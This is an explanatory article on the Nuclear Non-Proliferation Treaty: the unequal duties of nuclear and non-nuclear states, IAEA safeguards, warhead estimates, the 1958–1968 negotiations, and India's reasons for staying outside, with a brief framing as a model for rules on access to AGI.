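# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states, the countries that stayed outside, and the treaty as a model for access to AGI

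## What the treaty requires of each class of states

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, and almost every country belongs to it. Its members fall into two legal classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are nuclear-weapon states and keep their weapons for the time being. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which renounce such weapons and let inspectors check that they comply. In exchange, they get help with civil nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called this the treaty's "grand bargain" in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), meaning that other states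 will not build nuclear forces if those that have them move towards disarmament.

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Few treaties set out unequal duties as plainly as this one. Since 2023, this has interested people writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI) who want rules on which countries may have it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

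The treaty is short, with a preamble and eleven articles in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

### The date test

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a weapon. China, which first tested in 1964, was the last to qualify. India first tested in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel has never acknowledged a test.

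The treaty classifies a state only by whether it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), yet under the treaty's definition India is a non-nuclear-weapon state, like Luxembourg. Britain would still be a nuclear-weapon state if it scrapped all its warheads.

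The treaty does not bind India, which has not joined, but India's classification as a non-nuclear-weapon state limits how members may deal with it. Articles I and III(2) restrict what members may give to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", whether or not that state is a party. France may not help Pakistan build warheads, and Canada may not sell India reactor fuel unless safeguards cover that fuel.

The three holdout states can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which means giving up their weapons first. In June 1998, weeks after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* (United Nations, 1998). The resolution recalled that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, and urged both to join without conditions. Members of the treaty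 normally hold a review conference every five years, and the NPT Review Conference (2010) repeated the call to all states outside the treaty. Israel answered that the conference "has no authority over Israel", according to World Nuclear News' *NPT review concludes in New York*, and was right as a matter of treaty law.

### Who owes what

The table sets out the main articles for states that have joined.

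| Article | What the five owe | What other parties owe | What each class receives | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone; not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state get them | Nothing | Other parties: some protection against a newly armed neighbour | Nobody |
| II | Nothing | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, nor seek help in making them | The five: fewer nuclear rivals. Other parties: the same pledge from their neighbours | The IAEA, as far as nuclear material is concerned |
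| III | To export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | The same export rule, plus safeguards on all nuclear material in their own peaceful activities | Both: evidence that civil material stays civil | The IAEA for safeguards; each exporter polices its own sales |
| IV | To share civil nuclear technology as fully as possible | The same | Both: the right to civil nuclear energy and to take part in the exchange | Nobody |
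| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same | Other parties: the prospect that the two classes will one day disappear | Nobody |
| VIII(2) | – | – | The five: a permanent veto each over amendments. Other parties: a vote, and a veto only while on the IAEA's board | – |
| IX | – | – | The five: their status. All other states: entry as non-nuclear-weapon states | – |
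| X | Three months' notice, with reasons, before leaving | The same | Both: the right to leave | Notice goes to all parties and the Security Council; nobody has the job of judging the reasons |

The matching bans in Articles I and II leave gaps. The five nuclear-weapon states may not give a nuclear weapon to anyone, including each other, but Article I bans help with making weapons only when it goes to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States may therefore assist Britain. Another gap concerns what counts as transferring "control" of a weapon. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs are at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. Allied aircraft would deliver some of them in a war, but the US Air Force has custody until then, so on the American reading no transfer has taken place.

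The table lists no security assurances because the treaty contains none. A security assurance is a promise to help a state under nuclear threat or not to use nuclear weapons against it. The five nuclear-weapon states have made such promises only outside the treaty, and the terms have varied.

### Inspection for one class

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium, the other bomb material, as they run. A promise to use this technology only for civilian purposes is therefore hard to trust on its own, and Article III puts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in charge of checking it.

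The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they count and measure on site. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Safeguards can detect the diversion of material to weapons but cannot prevent it. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. A non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the NPT must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities, anywhere on its territory or under its control.

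Checking a state's accounts is a weak way to find what the state has left out of them. The IAEA therefore offers a further, voluntary agreement, the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. In 2010, 166 states had comprehensive safeguards in force and 102 were applying the protocol, according to the president's review in the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010).

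The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, because Article III(1) applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. Each of the five does have a "voluntary-offer" safeguards agreement, under which it chooses which civil facilities to open to the International Atomic Energy Agency and keeps its weapons plants closed. All five had also accepted additional protocols by 2010, and each chose the measures that would apply to it.

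Outside the treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group of exporting countries, sets further rules for nuclear trade by consensus. Article III(2) of the treaty can be read as requiring safeguards only on the particular items sold. The NSG goes further and requires comprehensive safeguards in the buying country, a condition that NPT members had endorsed by 1995. India could not meet this condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors, so the NSG had to grant a waiver in 2008 before its members could trade freely with India.

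Article IV contains most of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return for accepting inspections. It describes civil nuclear energy as an "inalienable right" of all parties, to be enjoyed without discrimination, provided they use it in conformity with Articles I and II. It also commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing countries, but sets no quantities or schedule. The five nuclear-weapon states have the same right to civil nuclear energy. Article V did reserve a benefit for the other states, low-cost access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but states abandoned that idea long ago.

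### A duty to disarm with no date

Article VI binds all parties equally, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. "Each of the Parties" undertakes to negotiate in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control.

Article VI sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament. Its only reference to timing, "at an early date", applies grammatically to the end of the arms race. The article also names no inspector and requires no reports. Article III, by contrast, required negotiations on a safeguards agreement to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement to be in force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations.

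States without nuclear weapons have used political means to seek the openness that Article VI does not require. Several submitted papers on transparency and accountability before the 2026 review conference, although BASIC (2026), a British think tank on nuclear policy, found that the concepts were still unclear. Meanwhile, nuclear-armed states have become less open. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile. SIPRI reported that France did the same in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron also ordered an increase in warheads. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, exchanged data on their forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. These decisions may have affected confidence in Article VI, but withholding the numbers did not violate it.

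### Changing the rules, or leaving

Adding a deadline to Article VI would require an amendment under Article VIII(2). A majority of all parties, currently 96, must vote for the amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors when the proposal is circulated. A majority that includes those same states must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

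The five nuclear-weapon states have a permanent veto over amendments to the treaty, while other members have one only while they sit on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The permanent veto protects the five from new duties and lets any of them keep other states out of their class. Admitting India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state, for example, would require amending the date in Article IX(3), which China could block alone.

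Leaving the treaty is much easier than amending it. Under Article X, any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must state what the events are, but it makes the decision itself. The rule is the same for both classes of states, but the politics differ because the notice goes to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a permanent seat and a veto.

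### Have the five a right to their weapons?

The treaty does not expressly give the five nuclear-weapon states a right to possess nuclear weapons, let alone a permanent one. Article IX(3) only sorts states into classes "for the purposes of this Treaty", and Article I restricts what the five may do with weapons they already have. Lawyers and governments have drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of an express right.

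Many non-nuclear-weapon states, above all in the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, regard the arsenals as temporary, tolerated under the treaty while the five negotiate them away. The preamble supports this view by including "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles" among the treaty's goals. The International Court of Justice also supported it in a 1996 advisory opinion, which unanimously read Article VI as a duty to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as to hold them.

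The rival reading starts from the ordinary rule that a state keeps any right it has not agreed to give up. The five nuclear-weapon states agreed to negotiate on disarmament, but not to give up their weapons by any date. The preamble ties the liquidation of stockpiles to a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which nobody has come close to writing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide on its future. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, including its unequal duties.

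The first reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because a clause committing the five to negotiate disarmament makes little sense if they also have a permanent right to nuclear weapons. The second better describes what anyone can enforce, since the five breach no article by possessing the weapons and their duty to negotiate has no deadline. A non-nuclear-weapon state, by contrast, plainly violates the treaty if it has even one undeclared bomb.

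### Who is outside, and how many warheads there are

The treaty has 191 parties, or 190 without North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The other members have never settled whether that withdrawal was valid. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons. Iran is still a party, though its parliament was debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

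Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The military stockpile consists of the warheads a state could use, some only after preparation. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Position under the NPT | Military stockpile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | 5,042 |
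| Russia | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Disputed | 60 | 60 |
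| **All nine** | | | **9,745** | **12,187** |

The numbers are approximate, and the evidence for Israel and North Korea is especially thin, but the proportions are clear. The five hold about 96 per cent of the world's warheads, and the three holdouts together have about 450. The size of a state's arsenal does not indicate its legal class, since India's is only somewhat smaller than Britain's.

The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are taking apart old warheads. Usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year. Most of that rise comes from a higher estimate for Russia, which Kristensen and Korda attribute largely to a reassessment of its shorter-range weapons. The other 40 or so come from their higher estimates for China, India and North Korea.

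## How the unequal bargain was negotiated, 1958–1968

In the early 1960s American officials expected far more nuclear-armed states than today's nine. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President John F. Kennedy a secret study that Carl Robichaud describes in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy publicly warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s.

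China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. The superpowers spent much of the negotiation on what some of these four countries wanted in return.

Ireland had proposed the two classes before McNamara drew up his list. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly on the danger of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. He withdrew it for lack of support but raised the issue again every year, and on 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution 1665. It called for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would keep control of them and withhold the information needed to make them, while all other states would promise not to make or acquire any. The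 Irish plan set no conditions on existing arsenals. Articles I and II of the NPT follow its outline.

### Five principles

The negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. France left its seat empty. Eight members belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August 1965 and the Soviet Union a rival one on 24 September, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

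The eight non-aligned states responded with their own principles. On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted these principles in resolution 2028 and asked the Geneva committee to base the treaty on them.

| Principle in resolution 2028 | What the 1968 treaty contains | How far the treaty meets it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No loopholes through which any power could spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly | Articles I and II ban transfer and acquisition, but nuclear-weapon states may help each other, and American bombs may stay on allied soil | Mostly |
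| (b) An "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers | A verified ban for one class; for both, a duty to negotiate on disarmament that nobody verifies | Governments still disagree |
| (c) A step towards general disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular | Article VI and parts of the preamble, without any actual measure of disarmament | As a promise only |
| (d) Acceptable and workable provisions to make the treaty effective | IAEA inspection of civil nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states | For one class |
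| (e) No harm to regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out | Article VII protects such treaties | Fully |

The resolution did not define an acceptable balance, so governments were free to measure it as they liked. Cyprus's delegate said that the principle of balance reflected the wishes of states without the bomb, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965). Pakistan's delegate asked whether the resolution's principles were a moral appeal or conditions that any treaty would have to meet, but the meeting adjourned before anyone replied. The UN Secretariat's *Subject index to annex III of the report of the Conference* (1968) shows that all 17 delegations active in Geneva commented on the balance in 1967 and 1968. India did so at six meetings, more than any other country.

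### The superpowers agree on the ban

Washington and Moscow had their own dispute, mainly over West Germany. The United States had been considering a "multilateral force", a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries. Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. An internal history of the Johnson years, since made public, describes how the two sides settled the matter (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 2025). By September 1966 the United States would accept a treaty that ruled out the fleet, provided it did not have to renounce the fleet openly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, suggested that the treaty state only what it prohibited. This let Washington keep NATO's other nuclear arrangements without Moscow having to endorse them. The negotiators had tentative texts of Articles I and II by December.

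As the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) points out, Washington was bargaining with its allies as well as with Moscow. It had not consulted them on the wording, and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly attacked the chief American negotiator, William Foster. The United States reassured the allies with written interpretations:

- The treaty covered warheads and bombs, but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them.
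- NATO members could go on planning together for nuclear defence.
- American weapons could stay on allied territory, and the treaty would no longer apply after a decision to go to war.
- A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France.

Foster gave these interpretations to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, in April 1967. The Soviet government neither accepted nor rejected them. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that rejection would have wrecked the treaty. Silence left both governments free to hold their own views.

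On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the committee. Each had eight articles, three fewer than the final treaty. The article on inspection was blank. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, as an intention, and the treaty was to last indefinitely.

### Who would be inspected

The inspection article stayed blank for almost five months because of Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, which had its own inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspection amounted to allies inspecting one another. West Germany, Italy and the other Euratom members without nuclear weapons feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that France, which would not sign, would gain a commercial advantage by escaping inspection.

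Some State Department officials were ready to accept an article that encouraged inspection without requiring it. Foster's agency resisted, partly because the US Senate might have rejected a treaty without compulsory safeguards. In January 1968 Roshchin accepted an American text under which states could negotiate with the IAEA individually or as a group. Euratom could keep its inspectors, and the IAEA would use their records as long as it could satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material.

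Even friendly governments disliked inspecting only the non-nuclear states. Sweden proposed extending safeguards by stages to the nuclear powers' civil plants, and India wanted international controls on all parties. The superpowers rejected both proposals because Moscow would not allow inspectors on Soviet territory. In October 1967 an Indian diplomat, K.P. Jain, complained about this to an Australian colleague, Michael McKeown, who reported the conversation in *Memorandum from McKeown to Plimsoll* (McKeown, 1967). Jain accepted that such a treaty had to discriminate, but saw no reason for it to discriminate more than necessary, a point he credited to the Canadians. McKeown agreed about the inspections, but answered the larger complaint by saying that discrimination was inevitable because no other country could match the nuclear superpowers.

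In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson met part of the objection by offering to put all American nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer. Canada told the committee that the offers had helped it accept a one-sided article, but they were voluntary and remained outside the treaty.

### What states without the bomb gained

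Governments without nuclear weapons insisted that the treaty not hold back their nuclear industries. In May 1967 the United States accepted a short Soviet article that recognised the right to use nuclear energy peacefully and to take part in exchanges of information. Mexico asked for more, and the superpowers added a general duty to cooperate in developing civil nuclear energy.

Other requests failed at first. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. Washington thought this was too much to give in return for signatures, and Moscow also disliked it. Nigeria wanted a firm duty to "facilitate" exchanges. Foster replied on 13 March 1968 that the obligation had to be general, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim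 Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting* (1968). Three months later, when the superpowers were short of votes in New York, the final text committed all parties to facilitate exchanges and extended these beyond information to equipment and materials.

Brazil and India also wanted to develop "peaceful" nuclear explosives. The superpowers refused, because any such device could serve as a bomb. Instead they took up a Mexican proposal that became Article V, which promised states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost.

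The disarmament clause began as a Mexican amendment in 1967. The superpowers removed its mention of a complete ban on nuclear tests but kept the duty to negotiate in good faith. In early 1968, a Swedish amendment added the words "at an early date" and an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament, and the preamble gained a reference to the test ban.

*Selected key documents from UK state papers*, a compendium drawn mostly from Foreign Office files, finds that negotiators gave relatively little attention to peaceful use and disarmament and worried far more about NATO's nuclear arrangements and IAEA safeguards. This probably describes Britain and the superpowers well. But the articles on peaceful use and disarmament mattered most to states without nuclear weapons, and the UN Secretariat lists statements on disarmament by all 17 delegations.

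The American draft of 1965 provided for one conference to review the treaty, and the Soviet draft provided for none. Moscow accepted a single conference, five years after the treaty's entry into force. In return, Foster accepted the Soviet rule, described earlier, that every nuclear power must approve any amendment. West Germany, Romania and Spain asked for automatic conferences every five years, but the superpowers agreed to Sweden's proposal to hold one every five years if a majority of parties requested it. They also accepted a British proposal to let the conferences examine how far governments had carried out the preamble, which contains most of the treaty's disarmament goals.

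The treaty's duration mattered most to industrial states that could have built a bomb. Italy wanted a limit of 15 or 20 years, and West Germany and Japan also objected to a permanent treaty. The United States suggested a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. The Soviet Union agreed in January 1968, but struck out a sentence that would have let any party leave freely at that point. Italy asked for this right again in February, and Foster declined, calling the existing terms a realistic compromise. The 25-year limit gave non-nuclear-weapon states one occasion when the nuclear powers would need their votes, and they used that occasion in 1995.

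### What the superpowers refused

Italy and Japan came closest to obtaining a deadline for disarmament. Early in 1967 they suggested that a country should be free to leave the treaty if the nuclear powers had made no progress on disarmament within five years. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told Italy's ambassador that Moscow would never accept this and that Italy seemed to be rejecting non-proliferation itself.

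Proposals for firmer disarmament duties were no more successful. Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a nuclear disarmament treaty at the earliest possible date and give the savings to developing countries. Romania wanted them to bring about nuclear disarmament as soon as possible. Spain proposed an obligation to destroy weapons, and India proposed a halt to the production of fissile material for bombs. The superpowers refused to put any specific measure in the treaty, and they could not agree on one between themselves. In May 1968 the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to mention limits on strategic missiles.

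Foster defended the outcome to the committee as "the maximum area of agreement now obtainable". He argued that governments that wanted disarmament would bear a heavy responsibility if they rejected a first step because it was too small. He fairly described what the two superpowers would sign, but in doing so he also admitted that they had set the limit themselves.

Security assurances were harder to negotiate, because a state giving up the bomb could reasonably ask who would protect it. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. Washington refused because this would have excluded West Germany, which hosted American weapons. The American alternative would have protected any non-nuclear state that was not taking part in an attack with a nuclear power's help. Moscow refused because this would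 have treated West Germany like a country with no nuclear weapons on its soil, so the negotiations produced no promise of non-use.

A promise to help states attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons was easier to draft because it could be vague. Rusk told Gromyko in June 1967 that a real commitment might pull the United States into war with the Soviet Union, for instance if Moscow backed China against India. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain therefore kept the promise out of the treaty and took it to the UN Security Council, which adopted resolution 255 on 19 June 1968. The resolution recognised that a nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear-weapon state would require the Council, above all its nuclear-armed members, to act immediately. It also welcomed some governments' stated intention to help a victim that had joined the treaty.

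Ten members of the Security Council voted for resolution 255, none voted against, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concedes that the resolution added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter, and Washington told its embassies that it was taking on no "new legal obligations". A permanent member could also veto any action against itself.

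### The vote of June 1968

The superpowers submitted a joint draft on 11 March 1968 and took it to the General Assembly in April. They were in a hurry because states without nuclear weapons had called their own conference for August, and the United States feared that those states would make unacceptable demands there.

On 13 May the American and Soviet delegations counted their support and found only 60 to 80 certain votes among 124 members. They decided to win more by making what they privately called "cosmetic changes" to the treaty. These changes gave Latin American governments, led by Mexico, the stronger wording on civil nuclear exchanges and a preamble paragraph on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Twenty more countries, thirteen of them Latin American, then sponsored the resolution commending the treaty.

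The Assembly adopted that resolution on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributes all four votes to the influence of China, which had denounced the draft as American and Soviet collusion against China. That explanation fits Albania, a Chinese ally, but is weaker for Tanzania and Zambia, because resentment of the treaty was common in Africa. Ghana, Kenya and others thought the security assurances inadequate, and were angry that Washington was pressing them to endorse a treaty that South Africa, then close to a bomb, was not ready to sign.

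The abstainers listed by the IAEA had different reasons. France said it would not sign the treaty but would behave as if it had. Brazil's foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, had accused the superpowers of denying developing countries an independent technology. Burma and Spain had tried and failed to get stronger disarmament obligations. India announced it would not sign.

Voting for the resolution did not commit a country to join the treaty, and Israel and South Africa both voted for it but stayed out at the time. On 1 July, the day the treaty opened for signature, 62 countries signed it, but not West Germany, Japan, Sweden, Italy or Australia.

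### Why states that could have built the bomb joined

West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Its main concern was that the treaty might weaken the American commitment to defend it or harm its nuclear industry. It asked for a clause against nuclear blackmail and did not get one, but it obtained the American interpretations on NATO, the arrangement for Euratom and a promise of nuclear fuel for peaceful use under safeguards. On the day the treaty opened for signature, Johnson also declared that the United States would honour its existing alliances.

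West Germany was the country Moscow most wanted in the treaty, and Roshchin had told Foster that the Soviet Union would not complete its ratification until West Germany had ratified. West German politicians were divided. The Social Democrats mostly favoured the treaty, while Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, led strong opposition among conservatives. The Social Democrat Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed on 28 November, four days after the Soviet Union agreed to ratify. West Germany did not ratify until 1975.

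Japan's concerns were mainly industrial. Its officials thought IAEA inspections were too intrusive and feared that the treaty would restrict advanced reactors. In November 1967, American experts assured them that fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they use, did not count as explosive devices. Research on uranium enrichment would also remain legal. Japan signed the treaty in February 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976.

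Australia asked how close it could legally come to building a nuclear weapon. Prime Minister John Gorton was reluctant to give up the option of building one, and his officials did not want to fall behind if India or Japan joined the treaty and suddenly left it. Visiting Americans told them in 1968 that Australia could enrich uranium and stockpile fissile material under safeguards, and could study plutonium metal in the laboratory. They said that work on the initiators that start a chain reaction would look suspicious, and that a prototype bomb would break the treaty. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973.

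These three allies therefore gave up less by joining than the treaty's text suggests. They kept American protection and most of the technology they would need if they later decided to build a bomb. Robichaud likewise treats alliance guarantees as a main reason countries able to build the bomb chose not to.

Sweden had no ally to protect it and had seriously considered building its own bomb in the 1950s. By the mid-1960s its government was moving away from that option and put its effort into arms control, with Alva Myrdal as its chief delegate in Geneva. Sweden publicly called for parallel talks on a test ban and on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, but privately told the Americans that its support for the treaty did not depend on those talks. It signed in August 1968 and ratified in January 1970, before the treaty entered into force.

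## Why India refused to sign and then tested, 1964–1998

China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Some Indian politicians responded by calling for an Indian bomb. The government kept its policy of not building one and continued to press for disarmament, as it had since 1954, when Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a halt to nuclear tests. But Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, also began looking into an underground nuclear explosion, according to *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an essay by Jaswant Singh, who advised a later prime minister on foreign affairs.

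India sought protection abroad as well. In April 1967 L.K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, visited Moscow, Washington and London to ask for guarantees against nuclear attack. President Johnson and Robert McNamara supported the idea, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. The talks produced no agreement, partly because Indian officials concluded that foreign promises would not protect India in a nuclear war. Singh later wrote that no guarantees were offered, but he left out India's own doubts about them.

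### The case India made in Geneva

V.C. Trivedi, India's representative in the Geneva disarmament committee, made the public case against the treaty. The non-aligned states had asked for a balance of obligations, which some delegates took as a demand for payment. On 27 June 1967, ten days after China exploded its first hydrogen bomb, Trivedi told them that nobody wanted compensation (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting*, 1967). He distinguished disarmament, which reduces arsenals, from "non-armament", which stops countries making more weapons. He argued that a treaty against proliferation was about non-armament, so the countries that already had nuclear weapons should stop making them too. He also rejected the "insidious and mischievous allegation" that a country opposing a discriminatory treaty must want the bomb.

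In August the superpowers submitted their draft, which mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Trivedi answered on 28 September that there was no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). If it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to stop producing weapons, he said, it was equally unrealistic to expect threatened countries to welcome a treaty that made them less secure. He thought security assurances could come only later, because the danger came from arsenals that the treaty would allow to grow.

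Trivedi wanted the same inspections for all countries. He thought inspecting the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium would be enough, without inspecting mines and reactors. He also worried that the draft provided no check on nuclear powers handing weapons to others, since China had refused to sign any such treaty. He asked the superpowers to delete every mention of "peaceful" nuclear explosives, which India wanted to be free to develop.

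He asked for less on disarmament itself than his speeches might suggest. He accepted that the nuclear powers would not agree to a programme of cuts, and proposed an article in which they would solemnly resolve to take meaningful measures. Article VI of the final treaty came fairly close to his proposal.

### What officials told the prime minister

In April 1968, Gandhi's government had to decide what its delegates should say in the UN General Assembly's upcoming debate on the treaty. M.A. Husain, the ambassador to Switzerland, who also spoke for India in Geneva, sent Gandhi a top-secret note, *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968). The note listed India's four public objections and gave his candid opinion of them. P.N. Haksar, who had succeeded Jha as her secretary, then drafted the delegation's orders in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar,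 1968).

| Public objection | Husain's private view | Haksar's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty does not stop "vertical proliferation", the growth of existing arsenals | India's stance was "purely tactical"; most countries thought this belonged in a different treaty | Give it special emphasis |
| It has no firm link to disarmament | A fair criticism, though specific disarmament measures were hard to justify in this treaty | Vote for improvements, then explain that they do not go far enough |
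| It would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy | The distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable" | Stress what nuclear energy could do for India's development |
| It imposes inspection only on states without the bomb | Mention this lightly, since pressing it would only embarrass the Soviet Union | Maintain that safeguards should apply to all |

Husain advised the delegates not to dwell on China. If they gave the Chinese threat as the main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers might try to remove that reason by offering stronger assurances. Talk of the threat might also increase domestic demand for an Indian bomb. He criticised the assurances on offer because they were not binding and covered only states that joined the treaty. But he advised against voting them down, in case China attacked and India needed help.

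A committee of senior civil servants reviewed Husain's note and recorded its decisions in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers* (Husain, 1968). The committee accepted his advice to keep objecting to vertical proliferation, and to support better disarmament clauses while saying they did not go far enough. Haksar added that it was "safe to predict" they would fall short.

### Principle or a weapons option?

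A. Vinod Kumar, of a defence think tank in New Delhi, used these papers in *NPT@50* (2020) to argue that India's idealism concealed its pursuit of national interest, which included keeping the option to build nuclear weapons. The papers do show that the government decided early not to sign. Husain treated the decision as already made and told the delegates not to propose amendments, in case doing so implied a commitment to sign.

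India's position on peaceful explosives also supports Kumar. Banning such devices for every country would have satisfied the principle of equal treatment, but Trivedi asked for the freedom to develop them. That freedom was valuable to a government that might want a bomb, since Husain had conceded that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. According to the National Security Archive, Canadian officials were "unsettled" in 1968 to discover that India might be developing a nuclear device.

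Haksar's paper is the best evidence that the principle was sincere, because he put equality first even when writing in secret for the prime minister. He recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". That treaty did not affect India's option to build nuclear weapons. He added that the world was already divided by ideology, alliance and wealth, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would create another division. Refusing to sign would be a protest, he wrote, and was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open". In his view, India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone, but having them was neither necessary nor desirable. Kumar reads this passage as a sign that India wanted to keep its options open, but Haksar emphasized nearly the opposite, although by writing "simply" he conceded that the option counted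 for something.

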